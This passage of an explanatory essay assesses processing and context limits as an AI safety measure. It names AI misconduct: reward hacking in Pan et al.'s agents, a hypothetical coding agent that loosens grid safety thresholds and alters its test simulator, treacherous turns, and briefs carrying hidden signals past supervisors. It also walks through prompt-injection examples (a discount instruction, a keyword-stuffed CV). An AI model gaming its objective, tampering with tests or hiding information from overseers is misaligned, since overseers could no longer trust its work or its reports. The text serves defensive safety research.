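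The 2018 version also recommended building in human biases and listed 14 that might make an AGI safer. It suggested that the planning fallacy would stop an AGI from planning a takeover and that status quo bias would make inaction attractive. These suggestions are weak. People with the planning fallacy underestimate how long their plans will take, but they still make plans and often carry them out. Confirmation bias would reinforce a harmful belief as readily as a harmless one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warned that some of the biases cause irrational behaviour, and the 2020 version leaves out the list.

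They also acknowledged weaknesses in the approach. It assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks. Building a general intelligence under such heavy limits may be impossible, and the design offers no way to make a safe AI that is more capable than people.

In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, one reader objected that the plan works only if every developer adopts it, but each has a selfish reason to make its own AI slightly smarter. A co-author replied that he saw the limits mainly as a way to contain an AI during safety tests, and that developers who skip the tests are a separate problem. Another reader mentioned that chess programmers compete to win with fewer and fewer resources, and that their programs, running on a phone, can beat the best human players. A hardware limit that holds an AI at human level today may therefore allow much greater ability once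 programmers find better methods.

Human level may also be the wrong limit to set. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that AI systems could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. An AI that is weak overall could still be dangerous if it is very good at one thing or controls something important.

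### Weaker agents and flawed objectives

A more modest hope is that a weaker agent will do less damage when its designer has given it the wrong objective. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way its designer didn't intend. In the earlier example of the careless reviewers, working honestly was the best choice for an agent that didn't know which reviewer it had.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how reward hacking changes with an agent's ability. They trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they defined a true reward and one or more flawed substitutes, with nine substitutes in all. They trained the agents on a substitute, then scored them on the true reward.

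In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a side road. The true reward depended on the average journey time, while the substitute reward depended on the average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the side road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving fast, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

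Pan and colleagues varied the agents' ability in four ways:

| What they increased | Simulation | Score on the substitute | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | All four | Generally rose | Fell for 5 of the 9 substitutes |
| Amount of training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | COVID | No clear change | Fell slightly |

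The last row is the closest to a limit on attention. With less testing of the population, the agent knew less about the spread of infection and served the true objective slightly better. This result came from one substitute in one simulation.

For four of the nine substitutes, the true reward dropped suddenly as the network grew, because the agent switched to a different strategy. A designer who enlarged the network step by step and watched for a gradual decline might therefore get no warning.

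More ability sometimes increased the true reward. In another Riverraid test, the substitute reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points, so limiting the agent's ability would only have made it worse at the game. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without playing.

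These experiments used small networks that learned one task from scratch, so they are mainly of historical interest. A language model gets most of its knowledge from training, and a context cap doesn't remove any of it, so a capped model may still have the knowledge needed to cheat.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a theory of when weaker agents do better. It studies an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The paper compares this to recent reports of coding agents that changed tests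 to improve their scores.

Their first result concerns how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(Bern(*V*) ‖ Bern(*q*))

Here *V* is the lowest acceptable value, and *q* is roughly the value the agent would produce by pursuing an unrelated objective. *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. KL is the same measure of difference between probability distributions as before, and Bern(*V*) is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability *V*. The bound grows when *p* is small, because the designer then has to specify many acceptable outcomes in case the agent can't reach some of them.

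Marklund and colleagues conclude that the number of bits is impractically large, but their conclusion depends on rough guesses about *p* and *q*. With *V* = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* = one in a million, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. They believe the real figure is far higher, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but real preferences probably generalise in more complicated ways.

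Their second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent under a limit. The agent chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies to maximise

λ × (expected score on the flawed reward) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

where *P*₀ spreads its probability evenly over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A small λ keeps the agent close to *P*₀, much as the information charge kept an agent close to its habits. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little the reward reveals about the designer's wishes, some reward and some λ do better than *P*₀. The only condition is that some of the policies in *P*₀ sometimes turn out better than others.

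Suppose there are 1,000 policies that look alike in advance. Of these, 500 are worth 0.4 to the designer and score 0 on the flawed reward, while 499 are worth 0.6 and score 1. The remaining policy exploits the flaw, is worth −1 and scores 2. Each policy's probability is then proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its score.

| λ | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
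| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
| 6 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −0.96 |

As λ rises, the agent first favours the good policies over the mediocre ones, then concentrates on the policy that exploits the flaw in the reward. Its score on that reward rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the score can't tell when to stop increasing λ. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists but gives no way to find it.

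In practice, developers apply limits like this by keeping a model close to its earlier version during training or by stopping the training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce the value an AI can produce. They suggest that updating the reward as the agent works might lower the risk with less loss of ability. They leave open whether their results apply to models whose parameters are fixed after deployment, as is the case for most language models.

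### Reading less untrusted text

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. If the harness keeps that text out of the model's context when the model makes an important decision, the text can't directly influence that decision.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on this principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. One of the designs, context minimisation, deletes text as soon as it has served its purpose. Their example is a car dealer's chatbot:

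1. A customer asks for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount.
2. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers.
3. The harness deletes the customer's message from the context.
4. The model writes its reply from the search results.

The model does not see the discount instruction when it writes the reply. It does read the instruction at the database query stage, where the instruction could still distort the query, so the dealer also has to restrict what a query can do.

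Deleting the message also makes the chatbot less helpful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a service in which a model summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis to the patient. They compare three versions:

| Version | Remaining weakness | Cost to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the patient's message before the reply | Hidden instructions can survive in the summary of symptoms | The reply ignores anything the summary left out |
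| Delete the message and the summary | Hidden instructions can distort the summary but not the reply | The reply can't respond to what the patient said |
| Put the symptoms into fixed fields | Little room for hidden instructions | Symptoms that don't fit the fields get lost |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a chatbot answering questions about medicines use a model only to find the relevant passages in the leaflet, then show the user those passages. This prevents the chatbot from inventing medical advice but makes it less flexible. A malicious user could still persuade the model to leave out a warning about who shouldn't take the drug. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these drawbacks but don't measure how much usefulness each design loses.

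Reading fewer documents gives some protection when harmful ones turn up by chance. If one document in 1,000 contains an attack, an agent that reads 100 has a 9.5% chance of reading at least one attack, and an agent that reads 10 has a 1% chance. But attackers can often influence which documents an agent reads. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a recruitment assistant, a search picks the few CVs that best match the job, and a model summarises them. An applicant can copy phrases from the public job advertisement into a CV with hidden instructions so that the search picks it.

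One safer design for screening CVs gives each CV to a separate model that can return only fixed facts or a score. A dishonest applicant can still raise their own score but can't tell the system to reject everyone else. The protection comes from separating the documents and restricting what each model can pass on.

An ordinary context cap does neither of these things. It removes text because the context is full, usually after the model has read it and perhaps acted on it. The model might also copy a hidden instruction into its brief, where it would survive compaction. It might at the same time drop a rule from the user, as happened to the email agent. A tight cap on reasoning could make a model more vulnerable to planted instructions, since some models resisted them better when they reasoned for longer.

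### Inspecting a small state

If an agent carries only a brief of a few hundred words from one step to the next, a supervisor might more easily see what the agent knows and intends. A person can read such a brief in a minute or two, whereas a full history may run to hundreds of pages.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy made a related proposal, which they did not test. An AI would run in a test environment with an interface that shows which processes are running, when, and how much computing power each one uses. The AI would not be able to erase its logs or know that anyone is watching. They hoped this would let supervisors detect a treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for when an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns on people once it is strong enough.

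Tang and colleagues' game-playing agent offers some indirect evidence that limiting how much information an agent uses can help people monitor it. The researchers could see which ten patches of the image the agent was using at any moment, but they could only guess why it had selected some of them.

It is plausible that capped agents are easier to inspect, but none of the experiments described earlier measured whether people could supervise them better. Belcak and colleagues, for example, recorded accuracy and cost. To test this directly, researchers could plant misconduct in some runs and give some reviewers the agent's briefs and others the full histories. They could then compare how much misconduct each group found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised.

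A short text can also be misleading. In the inbox experiment, one summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. A supervisor who read only that summary would have thought the agent was following instructions. The full record would have revealed the change, so supervisors need to keep that record even if the agent doesn't use it.

The choice of words in a brief could carry information beyond the plain meaning that a reader sees. A long brief can hold thousands of bits, and an agent would need only one to leave itself a hidden signal. The brief also reveals little if the agent can keep information elsewhere, such as in a file that nobody checks.

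### Files, tools and groups of agents

Many agents can store information outside their context. A model whose context holds only a few pages can read a long book by searching it, taking notes and looking things up again. Belcak and colleagues' agents handled documents too long for their context windows in much this way. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit would keep Wikipedia off the AI's own disk, but an AI with a web browser could still read it.

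The working-memory limit has the same weakness. The limit is based on a model of human memory with a short-term tape and a long-term tape. A computer with a tiny working memory can still carry out very long calculations if it can write intermediate results elsewhere, so the limit slows it down without setting a clear ceiling on what it can eventually work out.

A defender of processing limits could reasonably reply that slowness gives people time to step in, or that a designer can also restrict the files and tools an agent can use. In the second case, though, the protection comes mostly from the restricted access. For example, an agent that can't send email is safer in that respect however much it remembers.

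Limiting each agent's processing also doesn't limit the total processing of a group. A hundred agents with contexts of 16,000 tokens each can hold 1.6 million tokens between them. Bostrom described a form of superintelligence built from many smaller minds. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on his book, such a group is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

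Some tasks are hard to divide, because agents that each see a small part of a problem have to use some of their limited context for messages and may misunderstand one another. A designer can also limit the group by capping the number of agents, their total computing time or what they can tell each other. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, yes or no. A hundred of these models can pass on at most 100 bits, whatever the files contain. To make a group safer in this way, a designer has to know about and control all its members and connections.

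### Competition and accidents

A developer that limits its AI gives up some of what the AI could earn. In the discussion of *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, an online forum post, one participant asked whether a company that could build an extremely powerful AI would settle for a merely powerful one. Another replied that they cared only about cases in which people worried about AI risk built powerful AI first. That reply leaves out other developers, although governments and customers can influence them. Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to disaster.

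Competition matters less if the limit is temporary. The author suggested in the online discussion that a developer could restrict an AI during tests and remove the restriction once there is enough evidence that the AI is safe. But tests of a restricted AI may not show how it will behave without the restriction. Critch and Krueger warn that methods that work on today's systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security.

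Weaker agents may also cause more accidents. In Marklund and colleagues' model, simple or random behaviour is safe because an agent needs great skill to cause a catastrophe. They imagine an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. But an agent with access to someone's email or servers needs very little skill to delete the wrong files. Marklund and colleagues' conclusion is about rare catastrophes and doesn't imply that weaker agents cause less everyday damage.

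A processing limit reduces total harm only if it prevents more harm from the agent exploiting its objective than it adds through ordinary mistakes. Suppose an unlimited agent exploits its objective in 1 of 10,000 tasks, costing $100,000 each time, and makes an ordinary mistake costing $100 in 1% of tasks. Its expected harm is $10 + $1 = $11 per task. If a limit stops the exploitation but raises the mistake rate to 5%, the expected harm falls to $5. If exploitation were ten times rarer, the unlimited agent's expected harm would be $2 per task, less than the limited agent's $5. Designers can also reduce accidents by requiring approval for irreversible actions, but this makes the agent less useful.

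### When a cheap limit contains very little

A context cap that barely lowers an agent's success rate is easy to adopt, but for the same reason it is poor evidence that the agent is contained. Belcak and colleagues found that caps changed the accuracy of two leading models by only a few points on most long tasks. If an agent can still find and fix software faults under a cap, it can probably also find faults to exploit.

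The cap could be more useful if harmful tasks needed more memory than ordinary ones. An agent carrying out a secret plan over several weeks might have to remember many old details, and the capped agents did slightly worse on questions that required combining facts from several articles. But they also carried plans from one brief to the next during ordinary work, and could presumably do the same with a harmful plan.

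To show that a processing cap contains an agent, researchers would have to measure the agent's useful and harmful abilities under the same cap. The cap would be a promising safety measure if, for example, it lowered success in simulated break-ins from 40% to 5% but success on ordinary programming tasks only from 75% to 73%. If both rates fell by two points, the cap would save money but do almost nothing to contain the agent.

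Even a large drop in an agent's success rate might not be enough, because an attacker often needs to succeed only once. An agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. Researchers would therefore have to test how often the agent succeeds at least once when given as many attempts as it could realistically make.

Developers who use processing limits as a safety measure would also have to allow for training. Belcak and colleagues attributed Qwen 3 Coder Next's collapse under a tight cap mostly to its long-winded way of working, which a developer might correct. Training more than tripled the score of Wu and colleagues' search agent under an unchanged limit. A limit that restrains an agent today may restrain it much less once the agent has been trained to work within it, so developers would need to retest the limit after each round of training.
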